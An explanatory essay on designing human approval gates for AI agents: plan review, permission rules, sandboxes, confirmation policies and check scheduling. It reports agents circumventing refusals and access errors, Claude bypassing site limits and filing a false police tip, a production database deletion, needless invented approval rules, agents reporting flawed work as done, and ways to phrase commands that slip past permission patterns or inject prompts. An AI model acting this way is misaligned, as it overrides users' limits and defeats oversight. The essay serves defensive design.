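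I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the money was simulated, the bonus for a good plan was five pence, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. The tasks that people considered risky were also the ones with flawed plans, so we can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan. Newer models presumably write fewer bad plans, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and users would have more good plans that their edits could make worse. The researchers suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while the user is still editing. In the currency task, users would have seen two trades beside a single purchase, a mismatch that is much easier to notice than a rule from a tutorial.

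<br>

### Prompts that make people question a plan

One possible remedy is to make people stop and reason before they accept a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people on five writing tasks. For each task, everyone saw the same AI-written plan and the draft that followed from it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that the draft repeated: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a reorganization of meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary.

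One group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Afterwards everyone wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted flawed work without noticing the planted error.

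Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison does not show that either question works better than asking no question. The result therefore doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduced overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. It put the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at 0.45 times those in the control group, although the assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy. It also reversed which tasks were harder. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted inaccurate answers as accurate, in which case the assumptions group did give more accurate feedback than the control group. That is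 only a guess, and for now the evidence is too mixed to show whether the assumptions question improved accuracy.

The experiment also differs from a real plan gate because participants had already seen the finished draft when the questions appeared. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four read the plan first, while five went straight to the draft. Without a draft to read at a real gate, people might study the plan more closely, or they might miss errors that a draft would have made obvious.

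### What a 39% rejection rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of requests to run single actions. This is good evidence that users engage with plans, since they would reject far fewer if they approved them out of habit, but it is much weaker evidence that they catch dangerous plans.

Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for rejection. A user may reject a plan because it would delete the wrong data, because they prefer a different software library, or because the plan made them realize they wanted something else. Most edits in Magentic-UI were matters of preference, and some rejections of coding plans probably are too. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a revision, so a task can go well even if the user rejects two of three drafts, or 67% of the plans, before accepting the last.

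The rejection rate alone doesn't show what share of harmful plans reviewers catch. Suppose 5 plans in 100 would cause damage. The 39 rejections could include all five or none, and a reviewer who rejected 39 plans at random would stop about two. Measuring that share would require planting harmful steps in plans and counting how many users object.

The currency task shows that people can engage with a plan and still miss a problem in it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans in that study, 104 changed at least one, but most still failed to get both trades done because the plan's wording hid the problem.

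### A vague plan and a precise one

The three-step plan for cleaning up old branches did not mention the shared server, so a user who meant only the branches on their own machine would have had to think to ask about it. A question about the plan's assumptions might prompt them to ask, since the last step is only right if the user also wants branches deleted from the server.

A slightly more specific plan would probably have been enough to catch this error:

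1. Delete every branch on the shared server with "2024" in its name.

The user never mentioned a server, so the mismatch is easy to see. But a user who did want to tidy the server might approve this plan and lose a release that customers still use. They would need something like this, with invented names:

1. Delete these four branches from the shared server: `2024-login-fix`, `2024-search-test`, `release-2024` and `dana-2024-draft`.
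2. Leave the branches on this machine alone.

Now the user can strike out `release-2024` and ask Dana about the draft. Approval still fails if the user doesn't know that customers depend on that release.

Even with the harness enforcing this list, the agent may run into an unexpected problem. Suppose the server rejects one of the four deletions because someone has protected that branch. The agent might revise its plan to remove the protection first. Removing it would be a new effect on a shared system, so the revised plan should go back to the user, even though the goal hasn't changed.

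Getting the branch names creates a problem for the security version of plan-then-execute, which requires the agent to write its plan before reading untrusted content. The agent has to look at the server before it can write the precise plan, and it may read notes that other people attached to their changes to judge which branches are out of use. Any of those notes could contain an injection, so the plan that is easiest for the user to check no longer meets that requirement.

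A designer can get most of both benefits by splitting the job in two. The first plan only reads the server and lists the branches to delete, and the harness blocks all deletions while it runs. Ordinary software then shows the user the branch names and deletes the branches once the user approves. An injected note could still add a branch to the list, but the user would see its name before the software deleted it.

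## Approving single actions

Action approval is more exact than plan approval because the reviewer sees each command, purchase or email before it goes through. It also takes more of the reviewer's time, since one task can involve hundreds of actions. A designer must therefore choose which actions need approval and make sure the agent stops for them. A dangerous action, such as deleting a branch, can still go through unapproved if the designer leaves it off the list or the agent doesn't stop when required.

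### Deny, ask and allow rules

Besides deny rules and allow rules, Claude Code has ask rules, which trigger an approval request. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions in Claude Code, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule therefore doesn't override a broad one that is checked earlier. For example, if a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for a harmless command that lists stored files has no effect.

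With this order, a user who allows too much can't accidentally cancel a deny or ask rule. The drawback is that users can't write "block all of these except that one" and have to describe more narrowly what to block.

The command that deletes every branch with "2024" in its name shows how the matching works:

`git branch -r | grep 2024 | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete`

This line is four commands joined by vertical bars, each passing its output to the next. The harness splits the line and checks every part. The first three parts only list and rewrite names. The last uses `xargs`, which runs another command on the names it receives. The harness checks the command that `xargs` runs, which here is `git push`. An ask rule for `git push *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, would therefore stop the whole line.

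That rule also stops every ordinary push, so a user might prefer `git push * --delete *`. This pattern would miss the command above, because it matches only if text follows `--delete`, and the branch names are added only when the command runs. It would also miss `git push origin :release-2024`, which is another way to write a deletion.

Anthropic notes that even the broad rule misses some pushes, such as `git -C . push`, and warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. The harness partly makes up for this in Manual mode by requesting approval for any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

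Anthropic describes a longer sequence for developers who build their own agents with its software. A request passes through hooks (scripts that can inspect or block it), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules. Any request these steps don't settle goes to a function that the developer supplies, which might show the user an approval screen. An allow rule or bypass mode can approve an action before it reaches that function, so the approval screen may never appear for the actions it was meant to cover. One version of the software prints a warning when it detects this.

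Text rules also can't account for what an action means in a particular project. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all the ".tmp" files in a project folder, which may be harmless tidying or destroy something the user needs. A plain-language policy can express such distinctions, but the model has to interpret and follow it, which Wang and colleagues think is no better than trusting the agent to behave.

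### Reversibility and size of harm

Someone still has to decide which actions go under which rule. Huang and Zhou propose sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do, and this settles the easy cases. Listing branches changes nothing, so it can run without approval. Wiping a live customer database is irreversible and very damaging, and a coding agent almost never needs to do it, so a deny rule makes sense.

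In the cases in between, how easily a mistake can be repaired depends on the situation as much as on the command. A user can undo an edit to a file that git tracks, but the same edit to an untracked file may destroy the only copy. A sent email can't be taken back, though an apology often repairs the damage.

Sometimes a designer can make an action reversible and skip the approval. For example, the harness could save a copy of each branch before deleting it, so that someone could undo a wrong deletion in a few minutes. Where this is easy to do, it seems better than an approval step, because it works even if nobody is paying attention.

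Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. They also point out that some actions are safe individually but dangerous together. An agent that issues 5,000 refunds of $20 gives away $100,000, though no single refund would look worth reviewing. They propose limits on the agent as a whole, including caps on how fast it can act and how much it can spend. A designer could combine these limits with a gate by requiring approval for any refund that would take the day's total above $200.

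### Asking at the edge of the sandbox

Another approach, which Codex takes by default, is to require approval when the agent needs to go outside its sandbox. OpenAI (2026) describes using this approach for its own engineers in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The designer only has to decide which folders the agent may change and which network addresses it may reach, rather than predict every dangerous command.

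A sandbox covers much of what text rules miss. According to the University of Vermont's support page on Claude Code, the program itself checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on a command and every program it starts. Both `git push` and `git -C . push` need the network to reach a shared server, so the sandbox's network limits apply however the agent writes the command.

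OpenAI adds rules to reduce the number of approval requests. Its engineers' agents can look at pull requests and read server logs from outside the sandbox without approval. The company allows network addresses it expects, blocks some it considers unsuitable and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its example of a blocked address is pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text. An engineer can approve an action once or that type of action for the session. An automated reviewer now handles many of these requests.

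A sandbox boundary is defined by access, which is only loosely related to harm. An agent can delete a week of untracked work in the project folder without crossing the boundary, while downloading a harmless software library triggers an approval request. The boundary also has to be in the right place. Wang and colleagues trace a July 2025 incident, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

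### When a review is worth its cost

When an action is neither obviously safe nor obviously unacceptable, a designer can compare the expected loss from asking for approval with the expected loss from not asking.

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and H the harm it would do, in dollars. Without a gate, the expected loss is p × H. A review costs c in the reviewer's time. The reviewer refuses a share d of harmful actions (the catch rate), so the expected harm that still gets through is p × (1 − d) × H. The reviewer also refuses a share f of harmless actions (the wrongful refusal rate), and each of those refusals costs L. With a gate, the expected loss is:

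c + p × (1 − d) × H + (1 − p) × f × L

The gate is worth having if this is less than p × H. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × H from both sides gives the break-even rule, which is to ask when:

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × L

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents on average, and the right side is the loss from the reviewer's time and mistakes.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $5,000 if executed. A programmer whose time costs $150 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each action, which costs about $0.42. The programmer also wrongly refuses one harmless action in 100, and each wrong refusal wastes $2, which brings the cost of approval to about $0.44 per action. If the programmer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, approval prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000, or about $0.68 per action, so it saves more than it costs. If the programmer catches only 5%, it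 prevents an average loss of $0.25 and costs more than it saves. The break-even catch rate is about 9%.

As with plans, measuring the catch rate takes experiments with planted dangers. Even a reviewer who misses most of the danger is worth $0.42 when the potential loss is large enough.

The table applies the same costs and the 13.6% catch rate to a few actions. The probabilities and losses are invented.

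| Action | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Average harm prevented | Worth $0.44? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the branches | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $0.0001 | No |
| Edit a file that git tracks | 1 in 100 | $20 | $0.03 | No |
| Send a customer an email | 1 in 200 | $500 | $0.34 | Not quite |
| Delete branches on a shared server | 1 in 50 | $2,000 | $5.44 | Yes |

The file edit is harmful more often than the email but does much less damage when it is. The email would be worth reviewing if the catch rate rose to about 18%, which is plausible because the reviewer can read the whole email and may know the customer. Using one catch rate for every kind of action is too crude, because reviewers probably catch a larger share of harmful actions when they can see the consequences.

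The rule only compares asking with letting the action run. Blocking the action may be better than either. In the $5,000 example, blocking would prevent $5.00 of expected harm per action and lose about $2.00 of harmless work, for a net gain of $3.00, while asking gains only $0.24. Asking is better when blocking a harmless action costs more than about $4.80. It often does, because an agent that can't take a necessary action may be unable to finish the job. But if an action is easy to do without and reviewers are bad at judging it, the designer should probably block it.

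### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats each request separately, but every request takes up some of the same reviewer's attention. Suppose a designer adds dozens of gates that each just break even, and the extra requests reduce the reviewer's catch rate from 13.6% to 5%. The $5,000 gate is then no longer worth having. A gate with a small expected benefit may therefore do more harm than good.

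A small chance of harm is also hard to estimate. If a team has watched an agent take 1,000 actions of some type and seen no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% confidence limit), three times the rate in the example. The team would need about 3,000 harmless actions to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, and that result would hold only if the agent, its tasks and its tools stayed the same.

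The rule handles catastrophic harm badly. It gives the same value to preventing a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million. A large company might accept that, but a small company should pay more to avoid the larger loss if it would cause bankruptcy. Some harms, such as a death or a leak of medical records, have no agreed price, so people can get almost any answer they want by choosing the price. I would use the rule for routine losses and handle catastrophic actions with deny rules, a sandbox or a second approver.

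Users can also overlook harm to other people when deciding which actions need approval. The user spends time reviewing actions and bears the consequences of wrongly refusing them, but a bad action may delete a colleague's code branch. A user who considers only their own losses will require approval for too few actions, so an employer should set the rules for shared systems.

Finally, a command that has been safe thousands of times becomes dangerous when an attacker works out how to use it in a prompt injection, and attackers will prefer commands that run without approval.

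### Teaching a model to ask

After choosing which actions need approval, the designer has to make the agent stop before taking them. The harness can enforce this, as it does with Claude Code's rules, or the developer can train the model to pause and ask.

A harness can only block actions it can identify, which is a problem for agents that use a web browser. A harness can check for the word "push" in a command to delete a remote branch, but a purchase may be a click like any other. Telling "Buy now" apart from "Next page" requires understanding the page, and the model does this better than any other part of the system. That is a good reason to have the model trigger the approval request, even though the gate then depends on the model's judgment.

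OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports early results for this approach. OpenAI trained the agent, which could browse the web and run code, to ask before finalizing actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests in July 2025, it asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The rate was higher for critical actions, at 100.0% for both financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as those on shared documents, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

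These figures don't show how often the agent asked for approval unnecessarily. They also cover ordinary mistakes, for which a few missed requests make little difference because the reviewer misses far more harmful actions than the agent does. If the agent asks before 91% of harmful actions and the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, the overall catch rate is about 12.4%, compared with 13.6% if the agent always asked.

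Prompt injection is different because an attacker who can redirect the agent may also be able to stop it from asking for approval. OpenAI listed user confirmations among its defenses against prompt injection, but in one of its browser tests, the agent resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and send it to an attacker. The test covered the model without the product's other defenses, but a confirmation that the model has to request is vulnerable to the same attacks as the model.

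OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some tasks altogether, including transfers between financial accounts. It refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks in testing, compared with 98% for a version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. A deny rule in the harness would instead block every transfer that matched it.

One safeguard, "watch mode", worked from outside the model. It applied when the agent was using its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account. The software paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation, which ensured that someone was there but not that they were reading.

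### What a written confirmation policy adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more recent and more demanding tests of models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, sales and project management. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions telling the model when it must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table shows how often each kind of bad outcome occurred for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

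| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

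The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. It cut Astra's by a little over a third and barely changed Astra's overall rate. Even without the policy, Astra made slightly fewer unauthorized transactions than Sol did with it. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the written policy probably repeated much of what the model already did. The card gives no margins of error, so small differences, such as the apparent rise in Astra's data leaks, may be due to chance.

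With the policy, Sol's data leaks fell by only about 38%, much less than its unauthorized transactions did. This may be because a purchase has an obvious point at which to stop and ask, while an agent can leak data during ordinary work without noticing the danger, for instance by pasting a customer's details into a document that too many people can open.

Astra's later tests were designed to produce mistakes, and they measured bad outcomes instead of requests for confirmation. Its 4.3% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse at asking since the 2025 agent's perfect score on financial transactions. But the comparison suggests that a perfect score on an easier test guarantees little. A store that lets an agent spend money would still want a harness that stops unapproved purchases.

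A harness can require approval for purchases even when the agent uses a browser. It can keep the user's card number and withhold it from the model, so the agent would have to call a payment tool with the seller, the item and the price. The harness would show these to the user before paying. It wouldn't have to recognize which click makes a purchase, because clicking "Buy now" without a card does nothing. This fails if the shop has already saved the user's card, so the agent would need a separate account.

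### Asking too often

A model could avoid every unauthorized transaction by asking before every click, and OpenAI's card doesn't report how often the models asked needlessly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, acknowledges that Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop for clarification and suggests instructions for developers whose agents keep asking for approval.

Under the instructions, the model doesn't need permission for read-only or reversible work. Before asking to deploy a change or publish a site, it should finish all the preparation, so that the user is approving a finished result. For the old branches, it would look up the names, check who last used each one and ask once. This is good advice because it saves the user's time and gives them more to base their decision on.

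The guide also tells the model not to ask about anything that the user's instructions strongly imply, which is riskier. "Clean up old branches" strongly implies permission to delete some branches, and Anthropic's agent went wrong by inferring too much from those words. OpenAI makes an exception elsewhere in the guide for clearly destructive or irreversible actions, but an agent that thinks the branches are abandoned may not count deleting them as one.

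Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found that a small change in wording can remove needless requests for approval. Chu studied long tasks that outgrow the amount of text a model can handle. The model writes a handoff summary, the harness drops most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. These summaries occasionally included invented rules about permission. In one case, a model wrote that it had to request approval to publish a draft on an internal wiki, although nothing in the task required it.

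Chu traced many of the invented rules to reasoning from before the summary. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, included the sentence "Some actions need approval." It didn't specify which ones, and the models often guessed. Chu replaced that sentence with one requiring approval only if the rules or the user's request call for it.

Two small models then worked through 24 kinds of synthetic office and coding tasks. Each task had a hidden list of what the agent could do freely and what needed approval, so Chu could tell which requests were necessary. With the old sentence, the agents made a needless request in 278 of 1,920 runs, and with the new one in 112. The number of runs with necessary requests hardly changed, going from 1,030 to 1,015. Most of the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b, which made needless requests in 118 runs before the change and 10 after. For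 Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 160 to 102.

A repeat on 60 new kinds of task gave similar results. Needless requests fell from 485 to 178 of 3,840 runs, while necessary ones barely changed, from 2,205 to 2,199. The agents also finished slightly more tasks. Unauthorized actions rose from 244 runs to 260. The difference was not statistically significant, but Chu didn't design the experiment to rule out a small increase in harm.

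The new sentence was true in these tasks because the rules or the request named every approval that the agent needed. Most workplaces leave some approvals unwritten. A new employee knows to ask before emailing the whole company even if no rule says so, but an agent with Chu's sentence in its instructions might not. Larger models may also respond differently. Still, a designer who has listed the actions that need approval has little reason to tell the model only that some do.

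### Where to keep the record of approvals

The summaries sometimes contained the opposite error, a permission that nobody had given or that someone had withdrawn. In one example, a person approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed it as valid. The agent went ahead in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced the false statement with neutral text.

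Such errors were rare, appearing in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's in one set of held-out tasks. In two sets of reruns, though, agents took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false permission, compared with 7 of 120 without it. Agents that kept the full history took no unauthorized actions.

Removing a false approval was more effective than adding a correction. In a separate test, Chu planted a false approval in summaries that had been free of errors, and the agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. When Chu added a statement of the true permissions, the agents still took the action in 42 runs, so an agent with two conflicting statements in its prompt may follow the wrong one. When Chu replaced the false approval with neutral text, the agents took the action in only 1 run.

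These results favor keeping the record of approvals in the harness. If the harness stores what the user approved and checks each action against it, a false statement in the summary can still lead the agent to attempt the renaming, but the harness will block it. The model can still use the summary to decide what to try next.

### Agents that carry on after a refusal

An agent may also stop, receive a refusal and then look for another way to do the same thing. OpenAI tested this by starting models just after an automated reviewer had blocked an action, with a message telling them not to try anything substantially similar. Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating a similar command, while Astra never tried.

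The models were much less likely to comply when the obstacle came from the software, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that it ran the tests without its usual safeguards. The two tests used different tasks, so the wording of the message may not explain the gap. But an access error is more ambiguous than an explicit refusal, since it may mean that the agent isn't allowed in or just that it used the wrong login. A harness should therefore make clear that a refusal also covers other routes to the same result, and should check for the more obvious routes itself.

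Agents have also continued on real websites when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less serious than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

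*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming that it might have information. Any reviewer would have seen that this was wrong, but a rule based on the type of action could easily miss it, because submitting a form is a normal part of using the web. A calculation of Anthropic's own losses would also have given the harm little weight, since it was the police who had to deal with the tip.

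Asking for approval works poorly in automated tests because often nobody is available to answer. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. A less drastic option is to let an agent read web pages while the harness blocks requests that submit anything. OpenAI similarly let the command line of its 2025 ChatGPT agent fetch images and certain datasets but not submit forms. Such a limit would block a false police tip without human review, though an agent can still leak information by putting it in the address of a page it fetches.

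## How often to stop during a long task

Most steps in a long task are too harmless to need their own approval, but an error in one of them can still spoil the work that follows. If an agent planning a trip enters the wrong arrival date on its third step, every hotel and restaurant it picks afterwards will be for the wrong dates. A user who looks only at the end has to find the mistake in a long history, then wait while the agent redoes most of the task. Checking every step would catch the mistake at once but may take longer than doing the task by hand.

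A middle option is to have the agent pause periodically so the user can check its recent steps. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a piece of outside software, then writes components and tests that depend on it. The developer may have to redo much of that work if they object only at the end, but may not know enough to judge the choice if they have to decide too early.

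### How people deal with an agent's mistakes

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, including booking a hotel, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. On four of the tasks participants checked only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. They didn't want to check every step either, and one said "I'd rather do it myself" in that case.

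When something went wrong, most of them did the same four things:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looked wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step. In one case, the agent's log said it had clicked July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
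4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

In 33 of the 40 trials, people reached the step of correcting the agent. Diagnosing errors and redoing work take longer when checks are far apart, but frequent checks increase the total time spent confirming.

### A model for placing the checks

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the time a task will take under any schedule of checks. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In slightly simplified notation, the expected remaining time is:

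```
T[i, j] = confirm(j)
        + P(steps i+1 to j all correct) × min T[j, n]
        + sum, for m = i+1 to j, of
            P(first error at step m) ×
            ( diagnose(i+1) + ... + diagnose(m)
              + correct(m)
              + redo(m) + ... + redo(j)
              + min T[m−1, n] )
```

The symbols mean:

- confirm(j) is the time the user takes to check the work at step j.
- diagnose(m) is the time the user takes to inspect step m while looking for an error.
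- correct(m) is the time the user takes to tell the agent what went wrong at step m.
- redo(m) is the time the agent takes to run step m again.
- P(steps i+1 to j all correct) is the product of those steps' chances of success.
- P(first error at step m) is the chance that every step from i+1 to m−1 succeeds and step m fails.
- n is the position of the following check, and "min" means the smallest value over all possible n.

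The second line covers a check that finds nothing wrong, and the rest covers a check that finds an error. The formula leaves out the agent's first run of each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

A program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. For each step i, it calculates T for every possible next check and keeps the fastest. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the program recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

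The chance of success can vary from step to step. In one simulation of a 16-step task, steps 6 to 9 succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the earlier steps and 95% for the later ones. In the resulting schedule, checks were closer together around the less reliable steps.

### A simplified formula

A much simpler version, which is not Zhou and colleagues' own, shows which factors determine how often to stop. It ignores the time for diagnosis and correction. Let c be the time a check takes, t the time a step takes, and q the chance of an error on each step, with a check every k steps.

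Each check covers k steps, so checking costs c/k per step. The chance of an error somewhere in those k steps is about qk. On average the error falls about halfway through, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps, which takes kt/2. The expected redo time is therefore qk × kt/2 for the whole stretch, or qkt/2 per step. Adding the two costs gives the overhead per step:

c/k + qkt/2

As k grows, the cost of checking falls and the cost of redoing rises. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at:

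k = √(2c/(qt))

If a check takes 20 seconds, a step takes 10 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong, k is √200, or about 14. The table uses the same figures for a 30-step task, with an interval of 15 because 15 divides 30 evenly. The steps themselves take 300 seconds.

| Schedule | Checking | Expected redoing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 600 s | 3 s | 903 s |
| Every 15 steps | 40 s | 45 s | 385 s |
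| Only at the end | 20 s | 90 s | 410 s |

Checking every step triples the length of the task. Adding one check in the middle saves only 25 seconds compared with checking at the end, because the total changes slowly near the best interval. If the designer's estimate of q is four times too high, k will be half what it should be, but the overhead will rise by only about a quarter. A rough estimate of q is therefore usually good enough.

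The approximation is accurate only when qk is small, because it treats qk as the chance of an error and ignores both new errors during the redo and the extra check afterwards. When the only check is at the end, qk is 0.6, but the true chance of at least one error is about 45%. A fuller calculation that allows for repeated errors and checks gives totals of 918, 401 and 427 seconds, so the ranking stays the same in this example. If 10% of steps went wrong, the approximation would give 770 seconds for checking only at the end, but the expected time would be about 903 seconds.

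Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) calls it Young's formula and writes it as the square root of 2 × (time to save) × (average time between errors). In the example, errors come every 500 seconds on average, so the interval is √(2 × 20 × 500), or about 141 seconds, which is again 14 steps.

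If the agent has to redo the whole stretch, for example because nobody can tell where the error was, the 2 drops out and the interval falls to about 10 steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested this version with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where it made an error on about 5% of steps. They tried three different amounts of work per check, and each time the interval they had predicted required the least total work of those tested. However, the checker was a program that never missed an error, which a person would struggle to match.

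### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their full model on 48 people, using a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted one error in each run, at the same point for both methods.

The model's checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them to a single check at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because participants had fewer steps to think about.

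The benefit depended heavily on when the error happened. The model's checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checks made the task 4.5% longer, since the agent had little work to redo and the earlier checks had found nothing.

This is good evidence that a few intermediate checks can beat a single check at the end, but the experiment didn't compare the model's schedule with checks at a fixed interval. In the researchers' simulations, the best random placement policy was only slightly slower than the model's schedule, which suggests that exact placement adds little when the steps are alike. A designer who gets the number of checks about right will probably get most of the benefit, and the simplified formula is enough to estimate that number.

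The simulated agent was also weak by the standards of late 2026. The researchers assumed that 87.5% to 93% of steps would succeed, which implies about one error per task, so planting one error was reasonable. A stronger agent would usually make no errors in a task of 8 to 16 steps, and the extra checks would then only slow the work down.

### Better agents and longer intervals

The interval grows with the square root of reliability, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can go twice as long between checks. With the same 20-second checks and 10-second steps:

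| Chance of error per step | Steps between checks |
|---|---|
| 2% | 14 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 0.5% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 63 |

Zhou and colleagues' full model gives a similar result. In a 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step if 70% or fewer of the steps succeed, but only one at the end if 99% succeed.

Agents now do many short tasks reliably enough for a single check at the end. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents score 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Most of the remaining errors are values misread from the screen. The agents usually report the work as done anyway, so the user has to check the document itself.

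Intermediate checks can still be useful on longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, at roughly 40 minutes per task. If each task consists of 240 ten-second steps and the score is the chance of getting them all right, the error rate is about 0.13% per step. The formula then gives a check every 55 steps, or about every nine minutes.

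A designer should measure the error rate on tasks as long as those the agent will actually do. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success often falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. One model completed 76% of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low, which would make the interval between stops too long.

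### Checking early

Errors may also be more common near the start. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs where they could measure the original error's position, the median was 18% of the way through, and the error was often a wrong assumption in the plan. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often early steps go wrong in general, but it suggests that an early check is worthwhile.

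Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They prove that if the reviewer rereads the whole draft at each check, so that later checks take longer, the gaps between a fixed number of checks should never shrink. They tested this on ten web pages, each built in ten stages, with language models as the reviewers. The average quality score was 7.7 out of 10 with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, 7.6 with evenly spread reviews, and 6.6 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. The difference between 7.7 and 7.6 is too small to mean much, but leaving every review until late clearly did worse.

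Checks can be triggered by signs of trouble instead of following a schedule. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared triggered checks with checks every 3, 5 or 7 steps, and the triggered checks cost less. The checker was a larger AI model, but a harness could call a person in the same way. Triggered checks would miss an agent that is confidently wrong, so some scheduled checks are still useful.

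### What the time model leaves out

Zhou and colleagues' model gives equal weight to a second spent waiting for the agent and a second spent checking its work. That suits their experiment, where people sat and waited, but many users do something else while an agent runs. If a second of waiting matters only a quarter as much to the user as a second of checking, the interval in the example doubles from 14 steps to 28. Checks are also more disruptive when they interrupt other work, which lengthens the interval further.

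The model also assumes that a check finds any error and that everything before a successful check is correct. But people missed errors in five of the 40 trials with the first eight users. Finding the right step to redo is also hard. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an automated tool for diagnosing failed coding runs. When the decisive error was in the first fifth of the run, the tool located it only 19–26% of the time. When the tool was wrong, it usually picked a later step. An agent that restarts from that later step will keep the original mistake.

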